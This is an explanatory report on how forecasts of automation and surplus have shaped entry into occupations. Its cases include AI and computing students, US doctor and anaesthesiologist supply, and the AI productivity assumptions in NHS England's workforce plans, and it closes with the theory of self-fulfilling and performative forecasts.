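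Students already taking computing degrees appear to be adapting more than leaving. In *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence*, Farooqi, Pu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 28 computer science students at the University of Toronto and interviewed 25 of them. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, students gave an average of 4.8 to the statement that they had learned new skills because of AI, or felt motivated to, and 3.2 to the statement that they had left a field of study or considered leaving one.

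The students' average score for career anxiety was 4.5, but only 11 of the 28 scored above neutral, so most of those 11 must have been very anxious. Students expected AI to take over software engineering and web development, and thought quantum computing and AI research were safer. Several were considering graduate school to get into those fields, and one worried that too many people would have the same idea.

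The researchers recruited volunteers through flyers and word of mouth, which may have attracted worried students. The sample also leaves out everyone who decided against computing in the first place, the people a forecast is most likely to have influenced.

Most of the decline in American computing enrolment probably comes from students who never started computing or who changed subject, rather than from students who dropped out of college. Of those who started a bachelor's degree in computer science in fall 2024, 85.0% were still in college a year later. This was the lowest rate among the ten most popular fields, but only 1.3 percentage points lower than for students who started in 2022.

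### How to tell whether these students chose well

The supply of new graduates won't fall far for some time. Even after the 2025 drop, the 83 American departments took on 19% more new majors than in 2020. If new majors fell by another 12.4% in 2026, in line with total enrolment at four-year colleges, they would still be about 4% above the 2020 level. As long as the same proportion finish, the class of 2030 would be slightly larger than the class of 2024. People can also become programmers without a computing degree, so a shortage of graduates may not cause a shortage of programmers.

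Staying away was wise mainly if beginners' jobs shrink faster than the number of people who want them. Suppose 100 graduates used to compete for 100 jobs, and a fifth fewer people now train. If jobs fall by a tenth, there will be 90 jobs for 80 graduates, and some of the students who stayed away will have missed a good opportunity. If jobs fall by half, as Amodei warned, 80 graduates will compete for 50 jobs, and far too few students will have changed course.

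AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, so Amodei's capability forecast was broadly right about them, even if his dates were too early. That makes his employment forecast more likely to come true, but programmers at those laboratories still decide what to build and check the results. Cheaper software could also lead customers to order much more of it. Amodei gave one to five years for the loss of entry-level jobs. That period ends in May 2030, just as students who start a four-year degree in 2026 will be graduating.

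Starting pay and employment in 2029 and 2030 will be the most useful figures for judging whether too many students turned away from computing. If pay rises quickly while employers struggle to fill entry-level jobs, the fall in entry will have been too large. If pay falls even though fewer people are graduating, the students who chose other fields will have been right, as were the young men who avoided working with horse teams. Researchers will need to compare computing graduates with people who had similar school grades and chose engineering or health, because a poor job market in computing could still be better than the alternatives.

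These students may work until the 2070s, so their first jobs won't show whether they chose well. A company that stops hiring beginners may have too few experienced programmers ten years later, which would benefit the students who persisted. But AI could equally be able to do experienced programmers' work by then.

Later enrolment figures should also help separate the effect of forecasts from that of the job market. If entry recovers as soon as companies hire more beginners, as it did after the dot-com crash, students were mainly responding to the jobs available at the time. Forecasts become a much more likely explanation if students still stay away after hiring improves. Carleton's 34 third-year students will be among the first graduates from a sharply smaller class when they finish in 2028.

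## Doctors: forecasts that set the number of training places

Universities can usually take more computing students when more people apply. Governments control medical training more tightly, because they pay much of the cost and each trainee needs supervised work in a hospital. Planners estimate how many doctors the country will need in ten or twenty years, compare that with how many it is likely to have, and fund training places accordingly. If they get it wrong, the country can end up with too few doctors even if as many students as ever want to study medicine.

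Two American episodes, both long enough ago that the results are known, show what can happen when people act on a forecast of too many doctors. Medical schools had expanded, and by the 1990s many people also expected changes in health insurance to reduce demand for care. Automation played no part in either episode.

### The surplus that American planners expected

In 1974 Charles Edwards, a senior American health official, told Congress that the country's shortage of doctors was over and that it might soon have too many, according to *The Expanding Physician Supply and Health Policy*. In 1980 the Graduate Medical Education National Advisory Committee, which advised the federal government, projected a surplus of 70,000 doctors in 1990 and about 145,000 in 2000. It recommended that medical schools cut their entering classes by 17%, according to Health Capital Consultants' *Provider Supply Series*.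 The Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's own research office, wrote in *Forecasts of Physician Supply and Requirements* (1980) that Congress "must rely heavily on such forecasts" when shaping its support for medical education.

The committee expected the country to have 643,000 doctors in 2000, so it must have thought that about 498,000 would be enough. The Robert Graham Center, which studies family medicine, found that this forecast and two later ones came within 5% of the number of doctors treating patients in 2000. The need for doctors was much harder to predict than the supply. If the country could use 29% more doctors than the committee thought, there would be no surplus. Schloss argued in *Beyond GMENAC* that the debate was shortsighted and that changes in the population and the economy could produce a shortage from 2010.

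The forecast probably had only a modest effect on the number of doctors by 2000. Health Capital Consultants link the forecast to lower federal funding for medical schools and falling enrolment, but the number of doctors was still within 5% of what the committee had expected.

In the 1990s forecasters still predicted a surplus of doctors in 2000, but their estimates ranged from 31,000 to 165,000, according to California Healthline's *Physician Surplus*. The lowest came from Richard Cooper, who thought the surplus "too small to merit changes in policy" and expected it to shrink quickly after 2010. Several medical bodies nevertheless wanted to trim training programmes. Health care was also changing in ways that the Institute of Medicine's *The Nation's Physician Workforce* (1996) called "radical, rapid, and unpredictable", which made any estimate of future need doubtful.

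The Balanced Budget Act of 1997 then capped the number of residents Medicare would fund at each hospital to roughly the number it had in 1996. The surplus forecasts made the cap easier to justify, but Congress also wanted to save money and might have limited the payments anyway.

Until then, the forecasts had done little to reduce the number of residency places. According to Psychiatric Times, the national match offered 22,348 places in 1992, 22,396 in 1997 and, even after the act had passed, 22,451 in 1998. Some hospitals did plan cuts. New York had 7% of the country's population but 15% of its trainee doctors, and the Center for Health Workforce Studies' *Recent Efforts in GME Rightsizing* describes how teaching hospitals there joined a Medicare project to reduce the number of doctors they trained, which was a major change of direction for most of them.

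### How much of today's shortage is the cap's fault?

Training places have grown despite the cap, which people often blame for the present shortage of doctors. The match offered nearly twice as many places in 2026 as in 1998. Part of that increase came from existing osteopathic programmes joining the match, but hospitals and other funders have clearly paid for many new places themselves. Anaesthesiology has been adding places too, although Becker's ASC Review's *8 things to know about this specialty’s struggling training pipeline* links the cap to slow growth in training for anaesthesiologists, the doctors who keep patients unconscious or free of pain during surgery.

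Student Doctor Network (2025) concludes that there are enough first-year places because they have outnumbered graduating American medical students every year since 2010. There are enough to give every American graduate a place somewhere, though many won't get the specialty they want. This doesn't show that the country trains enough doctors. Graduates of foreign medical schools take many of the remaining places, and the match still has more applicants than places. With more funding, hospitals could have trained more of these applicants.

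The cap has therefore probably made the shortage worse, but we can't tell by how much without knowing how many places Medicare would otherwise have funded. Hospitals that could afford extra trainees were free to choose specialties that suited them, so the cap may have affected the mix of specialties as much as the number of doctors trained.

### The year students avoided anaesthesiology

In the second episode, the effect came through students' choices. From the early 1980s to 1995, anaesthesiology was popular and its training programmes kept growing. Then a consensus formed that there were too many anaesthesiologists. Tremper's *Perfect Storm Survey* attributes this consensus to talk of health care reform, a workforce report by the specialty's professional society, and interest in "capitated" care, in which an insurer pays a fixed sum per patient however many operations the patient has.

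More than 1,800 residents finished training in anaesthesiology in 1996, but only 143 people entered the specialty through that year's match. Programmes recruited others outside the match, mostly graduates of foreign medical schools, and brought the class to about 800, still around 1,000 fewer than in previous years. Newswise's *The Time for Future Doctors to Enter Anesthesiology Is Now* gives slightly different figures, with 410 medical graduates entering in 1995 and 170 in 1996. Even 410 is low for a specialty that had been training more than 1,800 a year, so the fall had probably started before 1996.

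The surplus seems to have been small and brief. According to Newswise, only some of the doctors who finished training in 1995 had trouble finding the well-paid jobs that earlier graduates had expected. Students took this as evidence that the specialty was in decline.

The students who stayed away in 1996 would have finished residency in about 2000. By 2001 the graduating class had fallen to about 1,100, and estimates of the shortage ranged from 1,200 to 3,800 anaesthesiologists, or 3.6% to 10.9% of the number needed to keep up with the growth in surgery since 1994. Tremper puts the shortage at roughly 3,000 and describes rising salaries, particularly in university departments. Three intakes that were each 1,000 short would produce a gap of that size.

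This is the clearest example so far of a self-defeating forecast. Students heard there would be too many anaesthesiologists, entry collapsed, supply fell and a shortage followed. The forecast wasn't the only cause, since students had also heard that graduates were struggling to find good jobs, and the amount of surgery kept growing. But the shortage would have been much smaller if entry had not collapsed.

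Recovery took far longer than the collapse. Getting back to 1,800 graduates a year would stop the gap from growing, but wouldn't replace the people who never trained. To close a gap of 3,000, programmes would have to train 200 more people than normal every year for 15 years, unless demand fell. Projections made in 2001 showed the shortage ending in 2010 at the earliest, but if demand grew quickly, about 11% of posts would still be unfilled that year. RAND's *The Anesthesiologist Workforce in 2013* still discussed fears of a shortage, though by then newer growth in demand may have been responsible. In 2026 the specialty filled all 1,865 places that start straight after medical school, and according to Becker's ASC Review, 40% of the previous year's applicants failed to get in.

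### Productivity in England's 2023 plan

The government is deciding how far to rely on technology when it plans the number of doctors and nurses in England. NHS England, which runs the health service, published its first comprehensive staffing plan, the *NHS Long Term Workforce Plan*, in June 2023. The 15-year plan projected a shortage of 260,000 to 360,000 staff by 2036/37 if nobody acted. NHS England proposed to double medical school places and nearly double nurse training by 2031/32.

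NHS England planned a huge expansion of the workforce, but it also assumed that productivity would rise by 1.5% to 2% a year. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (2023) called this assumption "extremely ambitious". It calculated that productivity had grown by an average of 0.8% a year between 1995 and 2019, and by 1.2% a year in the last ten of those years, on a slightly different measure. The assumption lowered the number of staff the NHS was projected to need by 2036/37 by about 200,000, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Ambitious goals in NHS workforce plan must match reality* (2024).

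Technology was expected to provide only part of this growth, mainly by reducing paperwork. NHS Providers (2023), which represents NHS hospitals and other services, noted that the plan also depended on moving patients to cheaper settings. Ministers treated AI largely as a reason to revise the figures later. The health secretary told Parliament when presenting the plan in July 2023 that the government would return to it "every couple of years" so that training numbers could reflect advances such as AI (Hansard, *NHS Long-term Workforce Plan*, 2023).

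The National Audit Office, the public auditor, found several weaknesses in the calculations (*NHS England's modelling for the Long Term Workforce Plan*, 2024). NHS England took more than 15 months to finish the modelling, rather than the seven it had expected. The modellers had mostly finished after a year, but discussions with the health department and the Treasury went on until publication. The auditor also criticised optimistic assumptions, manual adjustments and results that it could not fully reproduce, and said that NHS England had told the public too little about the uncertainty. Because the government also pays for the training, it has reasons to prefer one forecast over another.

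### Fewer staff than the last plan projected

Labour won power in 2024 and promised a new workforce plan. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *Fit for the Future* (2025), a ten-year plan for the whole health service, it announced that the NHS would have fewer staff in 2035 than the 2023 plan had projected. According to the reasoning quoted in Pulse's *Refreshed NHS workforce plan to include ‘fewer staff than projected’*, the government wanted to plan for the staff its reforms would require, rather than the number needed to keep the present system going. The reforms would move care out of hospitals, prevent more illness, and make AI a "trusted assistant" to every doctor and nurse.

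In May 2026 the Financial Times reported on a leaked draft of the new workforce plan. According to pharmaphorum's *Doctors dismayed by report of NHS AI proposal*, the draft called the 2023 staffing targets "a path to financial ruin" and said that AI could "completely substitute" for some roles. The draft didn't propose cutting growth in every profession. Pulse's *NHS workforce plan must ensure GP numbers rise at faster rate* reports that the NHS might need 23% more general practitioners by 2035 than in the 2023 plan, at the expense of hospital staff. The table compares the 2023 plan with the government's later proposals.

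| | 2023 plan | Proposals since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in NHS staff | 2.6–2.9% a year | 1.1–2% a year |
| Productivity growth | 1.5–2% a year | 2% a year for three years |
| Extra nurses over a decade | 170,000–190,000 | 50,000 |
| Part played by technology | One of several sources of productivity, with AI a reason to revise training numbers later | A main source of productivity, with AI replacing some roles |

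The staff figures for the newer proposals come from pharmaphorum's report on the leaked draft, and the nursing figures come from the Royal College of Nursing's *NHS workforce plan ‘must be paused’* (2026). The productivity target is in the 2025 health plan.

The two governments' productivity assumptions are similar, so faster productivity growth can't explain most of the difference in staffing. The amount of work the NHS can do grows by roughly the sum of staff growth and productivity growth. That sum is about 4.5% a year in the 2023 plan, but only 3.1% to 4% in the draft, assuming 2% productivity growth. To match the 2023 plan with the draft's staffing, the NHS would need productivity to grow by 2.5% to 3.4% a year. The government must therefore expect its reforms to reduce the need for care, expect technology to save more time than its own target implies, or be willing for the NHS to do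 less.

The small difference between the draft's annual growth rates and the 2023 rates compounds over time. For every 100 staff now, there would be between 129 and 133 after ten years at the 2023 rates, and between 112 and 122 at the draft's rates.

### The call for a pause, and the delays

The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, responded in *NHS workforce plan appears to be a "massive, dangerous gamble" on AI* (2026) that Britain has 3.4 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 4.6 in Germany, and that some NHS organisations still struggle with decades-old technology. On 11 June 2026, six unions and professional bodies, including the BMA and the Royal College of Nursing, asked the new health secretary, James Murray, to pause the plan. They wrote that its assumptions about AI risked "overstating near-term productivity gains without sufficient evidence or safeguards". They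 also wanted the planners to measure current shortages first, because a model that treats today's staffing as adequate will underestimate what the NHS needs later.

By then the plan was already late. The government had promised it for summer 2025 and then for spring 2026. According to Pulse's *‘Refreshed’ NHS workforce plan delayed again due to ‘potential political change’*, Murray told MPs in July 2026 that the work was "largely done", and the department's top official said that possible political change after the prime minister stepped down had influenced the delay. There is no sign that the unions' letter caused the delay.

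In the budget on 28 October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, announced a review of NHS productivity and AI, "so staff can spend time with patients, not admin" (Pye, *Budget 2026*, 2026). He presented it as part of a digital overhaul meant to reduce government spending. The review could provide better evidence for the workforce plan, but ministers commissioned it months after they had a nearly finished draft that relied on such savings. By early December the government expected to publish the final plan in the new year (PoliticsHome, *The NHS workforce debate is focused on the wrong questions*, 2026).

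### Are the savings likely?

The government has a good argument against simply projecting past growth. In the 2025 health plan it cited an Institute for Fiscal Studies calculation that, on past trends, every working-age adult would work in health and social care by 2100. Planning for more of the same kind of hospital care would also commit the NHS to training people for jobs that might change before they qualify. The King's Fund, a health think tank, accepts that employing fewer staff than previously planned is "a valid political choice", provided the government can show why it expects fewer to be enough.

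According to the leaked draft, a 50% increase in doctors over the past decade had not improved access or outcomes for patients. But access might have become even worse without them, since the population was ageing and many patients had more complicated illnesses. The number of people in England aged 75 or over should rise by another 19% between 2026 and 2036.

The best evidence on the size of the savings is the Health Foundation's *Getting the next workforce plan right* (2026), which calculates that NHS productivity grew by only 0.6% a year between 1996/97 and 2018/19. The experts the foundation consulted in 2025 expected 0.7% a year over the following five years and 1% over the decade, if current trends continued. At 0.7%, the staffing in the leaked draft would let the NHS do only about 1.8% to 2.7% more work each year. Some of the government's 2% could come from a one-off recovery of productivity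 lost during the pandemic.

The Health Foundation also reviewed studies of how technology affects staff time. Digital barcodes for drugs and equipment tended to save time, whereas electronic records and robotic surgery were less likely to. New systems often gave staff extra tasks or made existing ones slower. When the foundation asked clinicians how they would use a spare hour, 27% said patient care and 17% said less overtime. Working less overtime might help keep clinicians in the job, but it wouldn't mean they treated more patients.

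General practice has already tried a different mix of staff. Since 2019 a government scheme has more than quadrupled the number of pharmacists, physiotherapists and other staff who see patients alongside doctors and nurses. Appointments per patient have risen much less than staffing. Some of these staff give longer appointments or do useful work that the figures don't count, but the experience suggests that one kind of worker may not be able to replace another quickly.

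However, most of this evidence describes older technology. Productivity growth before the pandemic is a poor guide to what AI might do in the 2030s, and the experts' forecast assumed that current trends would continue. The unions represent people whose jobs and bargaining power depend on the outcome. Their criticism of near-term savings is well supported, but it doesn't show how many doctors England will need in 2040. Sarah Woolnough, head of the King's Fund, described the risk fairly when she called the government's approach "a large bet on technology and automation" that could lead to an even larger staffing crisis if it failed.

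There is no good evidence yet that hopes for AI have reduced the number of doctors England trains. The government has promised 1,000 more specialty training posts over three years, and the Nuffield Trust's *Plan B* predicts that the new plan will expand training, though by less than the doubling of medical school places proposed in 2023. Money may also affect staffing more than AI does. According to the Royal College of Nursing, the NHS gained only 1,200 staff, or about 0.1%, in the year to March 2026, the smallest increase in thirteen years. This growth was far below even the draft's range, and it happened before the government had adopted the new plan.

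### Why an error in places can do more damage

Suppose a country has 1,000 training places a year and 1,500 qualified applicants. If a forecast of automation deters a fifth of the applicants, 1,200 remain and every place still fills. If planners believe the same forecast and cut a fifth of the places, only 800 people start each year. After five years the country has trained 1,000 fewer people, although it turned away hundreds of applicants each year.

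Students' mistakes can also partly cancel out, because some believe a forecast and others don't, and more of them apply when a shortage pushes up pay. A national planner's mistakes aren't offset in this way, because the planner makes one decision for everyone and higher pay can't create a training place that nobody has funded. More applicants therefore wouldn't end Britain's shortage of radiologists.

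Planners also learn about their mistakes late. It takes up to 15 years to train a consultant, according to the UK government's *What the NHS Long Term Workforce Plan means for you*. If the planners in the example waited until consultants ran short before reversing the cut, they would already have admitted 15 small classes, with 3,000 fewer students in total than without the cut. They would then have fewer consultants to supervise the larger classes needed to catch up. In practice they would probably notice sooner, but every small class they had already admitted would still produce fewer consultants.

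Recruiting from abroad is the usual way to fill such gaps quickly, but the government aims to cut the share of NHS recruits who come from outside the UK from 34% to 10% by 2035. According to the Health Foundation, the share of newly registered nurses who trained abroad has been above 10% every year since 1990. If the government succeeds, England will depend much more on having chosen the right number of training places years earlier.

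An error in applications can still be serious when there are few spare applicants, as happened in anaesthesiology in 1996. Planners can also fund too many places. In 2025 about 20,000 doctors in England were expected to miss out on specialty training, according to Pulse, and the BMA says some fully qualified general practitioners can't find work. Doubling medical school places without adding specialty posts and jobs would leave more doctors without specialty training or work.

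The most important forecasts for setting the number of medical school places are those for the years after the ten-year plan ends. A student who starts in autumn 2027 may not become a consultant until 2042, and could then work for another 25 years. Evidence that software saves little time today is a good reason not to cut hospital staff now, but it is much less useful for deciding how many students to admit.

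## What the cases share and where they differ

Of the forecasts covered so far, only the 1990s prediction that the United States would have too many anaesthesiologists clearly helped to cause a shortage, and that prediction was not about automation. In the table below, "supply" means the number of qualified workers compared with what it would have been without the forecast. The last column rates the evidence on the forecast's effect.

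| Occupation | Forecast | Who acted on it | Did entry fall? | Did supply fall? | Did a shortage follow? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse-team drivers, 1910s | Motor trucks will replace them | Young workers | Yes among the young, but it rose among the oldest | Probably | Perhaps briefly, around 1919 | Good on age, weak on pay |
| US radiologists, since 2016 | AI will soon read scans better than they do | Some students | No, though fewer applied in some years | Hardly | Yes, from other causes | Good evidence that the effect was small |
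| US truck drivers, since 2016 | Driverless trucks will take over long-distance work | Possible recruits and some drivers | Probably, where people heard more about robotaxis | Unclear, probably little | No lasting one, though drivers seem scarce again in 2026 | Fair on direction, poor on size |
| Translators, since 2016 | Machines will do most translation | Some students and universities | Yes in language courses, largely for other reasons | Unclear | Not in general | Weak on the forecast, good on the machines |
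| Computing graduates, since 2022 | AI will write most code and take beginners' jobs | Students | Yes | Not yet | Too early to tell | Weak, because the job market worsened too |
| US doctors, 1980–1997 | There will be too many by 2000 | Congress and some hospitals | Little at first | Hardly by 2000, probably later | Yes, but the forecasts' share is unknown | Weak |
| US anaesthesiologists, 1990s | There will be too many | Students | Yes, steeply | Yes | Yes | Good |
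| Doctors in England, since 2023 | Technology will save staff time | Government planners | Not yet | Not yet | There was one already | No sign of an effect yet |

### When lower entry becomes a shortage

Anaesthesiology was vulnerable because it had few spare applicants and its training took about four years. None of the automation cases combines both to the same extent. Radiologists train for longer, but their programmes had applicants to spare. Truck driving has no queue of applicants, but a new driver can qualify within months. Computing comes closest, since many universities teach fewer students when fewer apply and a degree takes about four years, but people can become programmers without one.

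Training places can go unfilled even when applicants outnumber them. APDR compared the numbers of radiology places and applicants in each match from 2018 to 2025. In 2023 there were 50 places for every 100 applicants, and every place filled. At 57 places per 100 applicants, 20 places were unfilled on Match Day, and at 64, in 2020, 35 were. Some applicants prefer another specialty or never get an interview, so radiology needs nearly two applicants per place to be sure of filling them all. Still, the 35 unfilled places were only 3% of the total, so most of the fall in interest reduced the surplus of applicants rather than the number of trainees.

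Application counts can overstate growth in the number of applicants when each student applies to more programmes. Becker's Hospital Review's *A bottleneck exacerbating the radiologist shortage* describes a New York radiology programme whose applications rose from 600 to 1,200 in seven years. According to Futela and colleagues, the average programme received 66% more applications in 2023 than in 2020, but the average student also sent 30% more, so the number of students grew by only about 27%.

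Long training delays both the harm from lost entrants and the recovery. The number of American radiology residents rose by 23% between 2010 and 2024, according to AuntMinnie, but the number of practising radiologists has grown more slowly, partly because each year's extra trainees are few compared with the existing workforce.

When training programmes close, a temporary fall in interest can become permanent. Translatio's *ITI steps up advocacy for UK language education* (2026) reports that 28 British universities have closed modern language degrees since 2014. The number of language students fell by 36%, from 125,900 in 2012/13 to 80,100 in 2023/24. Most of the students in the later figure chose their courses before ChatGPT came out, so fear of it can't explain much of the fall. But closures can keep entry low whatever their cause. They leave fewer graduates to teach languages in schools,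 and the Chartered Institute of Linguists, a British professional body, says recruitment of language teachers has reached only 43% of the government's target. Fewer pupils then study languages, which leaves the remaining universities with fewer applicants. A forecast that caused even a few closures could therefore keep lowering entry after people stopped believing it.

Employers can get stuck in a similar way. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models firms that either employ a team or automate, and that can switch only at random intervals. In one version, keeping a team is profitable only if enough other firms keep theirs. Suppose that threshold is 40% of firms, and a forecast scares enough firms into automating that the share with teams drops from 45% to 35%. Every firm that then gets a chance to switch will automate, even if the forecast turns out to be baseless. If firms get that chance every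 five years on average, only 13% will have teams five years later. This is a theory without supporting data, but it describes one way a forecast could become self-fulfilling.

Planners can reduce entry however many people apply, because applicants can't take unfunded places. The number of doctors England trains therefore depends more on ministers' beliefs about AI than on students'.

### How occupations make up for lost entrants

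When training is long, recruiting from abroad is often the fastest way to fill a shortage. In 1996, foreign recruits filled much of the gap that the match had left in American anaesthesiology programmes. Governments can remove this option, as the United States is doing with many foreign truck drivers and as England plans to do in the NHS.

Higher pay also brings people back to a profession, most quickly where they can qualify in months or already have related skills. The National Student Clearinghouse reports that enrollment in engineering and health courses grew significantly in spring 2026, while enrollment in computing shrank. Some of those engineering students could later move into software if pay rose enough. Higher pay adds far fewer workers where the number of training places is capped.

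Older recruits can keep up the number of workers, as they partly did among horse-team drivers, but they don't stay as long. Suppose 100 people aged 55 take the jobs that 100 people aged 25 turned down, and everyone retires at 65. The occupation has as many workers, but it has gained 1,000 years of work instead of 4,000. Employers will have to find another 100 people after ten years unless machines have taken over the work by then.

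### Why fear changes who enters first

Young people have the most working years to lose, so an occupation's age profile can change while its total size hardly does. Cavounidis and colleagues argue that the ages of the people an occupation attracts may be a better sign than its pay of what workers expect. They cite research on American telephone operators, who lost work as AT&T introduced mechanical switching. The share of women operators in the industry who were aged 16 to 25 fell from 80% in 1910 to 30% in 1940.

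That example also shows why it is hard to use age as evidence, since the machines were arriving throughout those thirty years. If machines take over beginners' tasks, as may be happening in software, an occupation can grow older even if nobody is afraid to enter it. In translation, it is experienced people who are leaving, whereas in software, the Financial Times reports that AI has so far helped experienced developers most. The translators who leave are responding more to lower rates and worse work than to a forecast.

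When a specialty has more applicants than places, fear of automation can also go unnoticed, because someone else takes each place that a worried student turns down. French medical graduates choose their specialties in order of exam rank, so a specialty can lose the top students and still fill. *Interventional radiology and artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that radiology fell from the most attractive specialty in France in 2012 to the seventh in 2017, and it links the decline to the promotion of AI. But figures for two years can't show when the decline happened, and it may have begun before Geoffrey Hinton's prediction, which came less than a year before the 2017 choices. In Canada, too, fewer students put radiology first during the 2010s, although the total number of applicants hardly changed.

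American figures show no such loss of the strongest candidates. The share of radiology applicants who came from US MD-granting schools rose from 56.3% in 2020 to 59.2% in 2025, according to Futela and colleagues. School type is a crude measure of quality, but this share should have fallen if fear of AI had driven away the students with the most choice.

When too few people apply, the less popular programmes are the first to have unfilled places. In 2015, before Hinton's prediction, American radiology filled six in seven of its advanced places, yet Shi notes that 55 of the 166 programmes had at least one vacancy. Some hospitals can already be short of trainees while the national fill rate is still high.

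### Three kinds of forecast error

A forecaster can be wrong about whether a machine will ever do the work, when it will do it, or how many workers employers will still want once it does. Until the machine works, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong about the machine or only about the date.

None of the automation forecasts in the table is clearly wrong about what the machine could do. The clearest mistakes about this underestimated computers, as with the 2013 scores, in which writing was treated as safe from automation because computers would remain poor at it.

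In truck driving, the error is mainly one of timing. Supply Chain 247 describes a study of driverless trucks by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body. If companies adopted the trucks quickly, the study estimated, 3.4 to 4.4 million of the 6.4 million driving jobs in the United States and Europe in 2030 would become redundant. Unlike most forecasts, the study sensibly allowed for people deciding not to become drivers, and it still found that over 2 million drivers could lose their jobs in some scenarios. With at most a few hundred driverless trucks on American roads in late 2026, the fast scenarios look very unlikely, but slower ones could still prove right in the 2030s.

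Hinton's forecast about radiology was wrong about both timing and demand. Software had not overtaken radiologists across their whole job by October 2026, and hospitals needed more radiologists because they were doing more scans. Software may still overtake radiologists later. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, points out that earlier technology mostly gave radiologists better images to interpret, whereas AI can begin to do the interpreting. If software becomes good enough to work alone, radiologists' employment will depend on whether demand for scans and for their other work grows fast enough.

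Of these cases, the American forecasts of a doctor surplus come closest to being wrong only about demand. The 1980 committee predicted the number of doctors well but badly underestimated how many the country could use. For translators, the official American forecast overestimated the number of jobs, while the researchers who predicted when machines would translate competently were roughly right. An overly optimistic forecast can harm students as much as an overly pessimistic one.

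The forecast that trucks would replace horse teams came true, so it needs no category. It is too early to categorize the forecasts about computing and the NHS. The predicted loss of entry-level computing jobs could still happen by 2030. In England, technology could save staff time later than ministers hope, or it could do so on schedule but with all the saved time going to the care of an ageing population.

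Errors of timing matter much less to students than to planners. If a forecaster predicts that machines will take over a profession in five years and they actually take over in fifteen, a student who stayed away was still right to do so, because six years of training would have led to only nine years of work instead of a forty-year career. But a hospital system that stopped training people because of the same forecast would be short of staff for those nine years. Errors about demand are more serious for students, who can miss a whole career if they avoid a profession that continues to need people.

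A forecast is also harder to judge if people acted on it before the machine arrived. Cavounidis and colleagues point out that comparisons starting between the forecast and the machine's arrival understate the fall in employment and overstate the fall in pay. In the invented example of the horse-team drivers, trucks eventually cut their number from 600 to 300 and their pay from $30 to $15. A comparison that began when people already expected trucks would start from 543 drivers and pay of $33. The forecast would then seem to have exaggerated the job losses, because some of them happened before the comparison began.

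### Why the list makes forecasts look worse than they are

People remember Hinton's prediction partly because a shortage of radiologists followed it, which makes it a good story for companies such as Marit Health. A correct warning that keeps people out of a declining trade causes no shortage, so people have less reason to remember it. Between 1910 and 1920, according to Cavounidis and colleagues, the number of Americans who looked after horses in stables fell from 63,000 to 19,000. The number of carriage and cab drivers fell from 35,000 to 10,000, while the number of chauffeurs rose from 46,000 to 285,000. Anyone who avoided stable work in 1910 because they expected cars to replace horses chose well, but nobody recorded how many people did so.

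This kind of selection can greatly distort the record. If 70 of 100 forecasts are right, and journalists and researchers write about half of the wrong ones but only one in twenty of the right ones, they will cover 15 wrong forecasts and three or four right ones. Readers will conclude that about four in five forecasts are wrong, when the real figure is three in ten.

Historians can introduce the opposite bias. Cavounidis and colleagues studied horse-team drivers knowing that trucks had replaced horse teams, and it is much harder to find workers who spent years fearing a machine that never arrived. Their test of the 2013 risk scores is fairer in this respect because it covers 301 occupations, whether or not they became well known, and the forecasts did better in it than the well-known cases would suggest.

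## What do forecasters owe the people who act on their predictions?

Students must choose a profession before they can see whether a forecast about it comes true, so they have to trust whoever made the forecast. How much they can reasonably expect from a forecaster depends on whether a public forecast can stay accurate once people react to it. Economists and philosophers have argued about that for nearly a century.

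### Can a public forecast stay true?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that no public forecast of the economy could be reliable, because businesses would respond to it by producing more or less, which would make it wrong. They would respond to a corrected forecast too. Twenty years later the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case, which he named the self-fulfilling prophecy. His definition, quoted in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023), starts with "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. In the usual example, people hear that a sound bank is about to fail and withdraw their money, which makes it fail. Young men seem to have acted on the forecast about horse teams, but it was not a self-fulfilling prophecy by Merton's definition, because trucks would have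 replaced the teams anyway.

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered Morgenstern in a 1954 paper, as did Herbert Simon in another that year. They argued that a forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for the reaction in advance. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the proof with a drawing of a square. The announced figure runs along the bottom and the resulting figure up the side, so a forecast is correct anywhere on the diagonal, where the two are equal. A line from the left side of the square to the right shows the result of every possible announcement. If the line is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal at some point, and a forecast made at that point comes true even after everyone has heard it.

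Suppose a profession will have 20% too many workers if nobody reacts. Each percentage point of surplus that a forecaster announces puts off enough students to remove 0.6 points, so

actual surplus = 20 − 0.6 × announced surplus

A forecaster who announces 20% gets a surplus of 8% and looks foolish. One who announces 12.5% gets a surplus of exactly 12.5%.

Forecasters need to know the 0.6 to find that figure, and in practice they rarely do. If each announced point removes 0.9 points instead, announcing a 12.5% surplus leads to one of less than 9%. Past reactions are a poor guide because they have varied widely. American students turned away from anaesthesiology in the mid-1990s, but radiology still filled nearly all its training places after Geoffrey Hinton's warning.

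Forecasters could try to find the right figure by trial and error. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied this for computer models that make "performative" predictions, which affect what they predict. A bank, for example, may charge a borrower more interest because its model predicts a default, and the extra interest makes a default more likely. The bank then retrains the model on the new data. The researchers call a model performatively stable if it fits the data that people produce in response to it, so that retraining wouldn't change it. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people's reactions are weak enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.

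In the surplus example, a forecaster who always announces the previous result will announce surpluses of 20%, 8%, 15.2%, 10.9% and 13.5%, gradually approaching 12.5%. If each announced point instead reduced the surplus by 1.2 points, a correct forecast would still exist, at about 9.1%, but this method would never reach it. Announcing a 20% surplus would produce a 4% shortage, announcing that shortage would produce a surplus of nearly 25%, and the swings would keep growing.

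If students take six years to qualify, the forecaster has to wait six years to see the effect of each announcement. Even with the weaker reaction, the forecaster would need 24 years to get within one point of the right answer, assuming nothing else changed. This is much like the cobweb cycle, except that students react to forecasts rather than starting pay.

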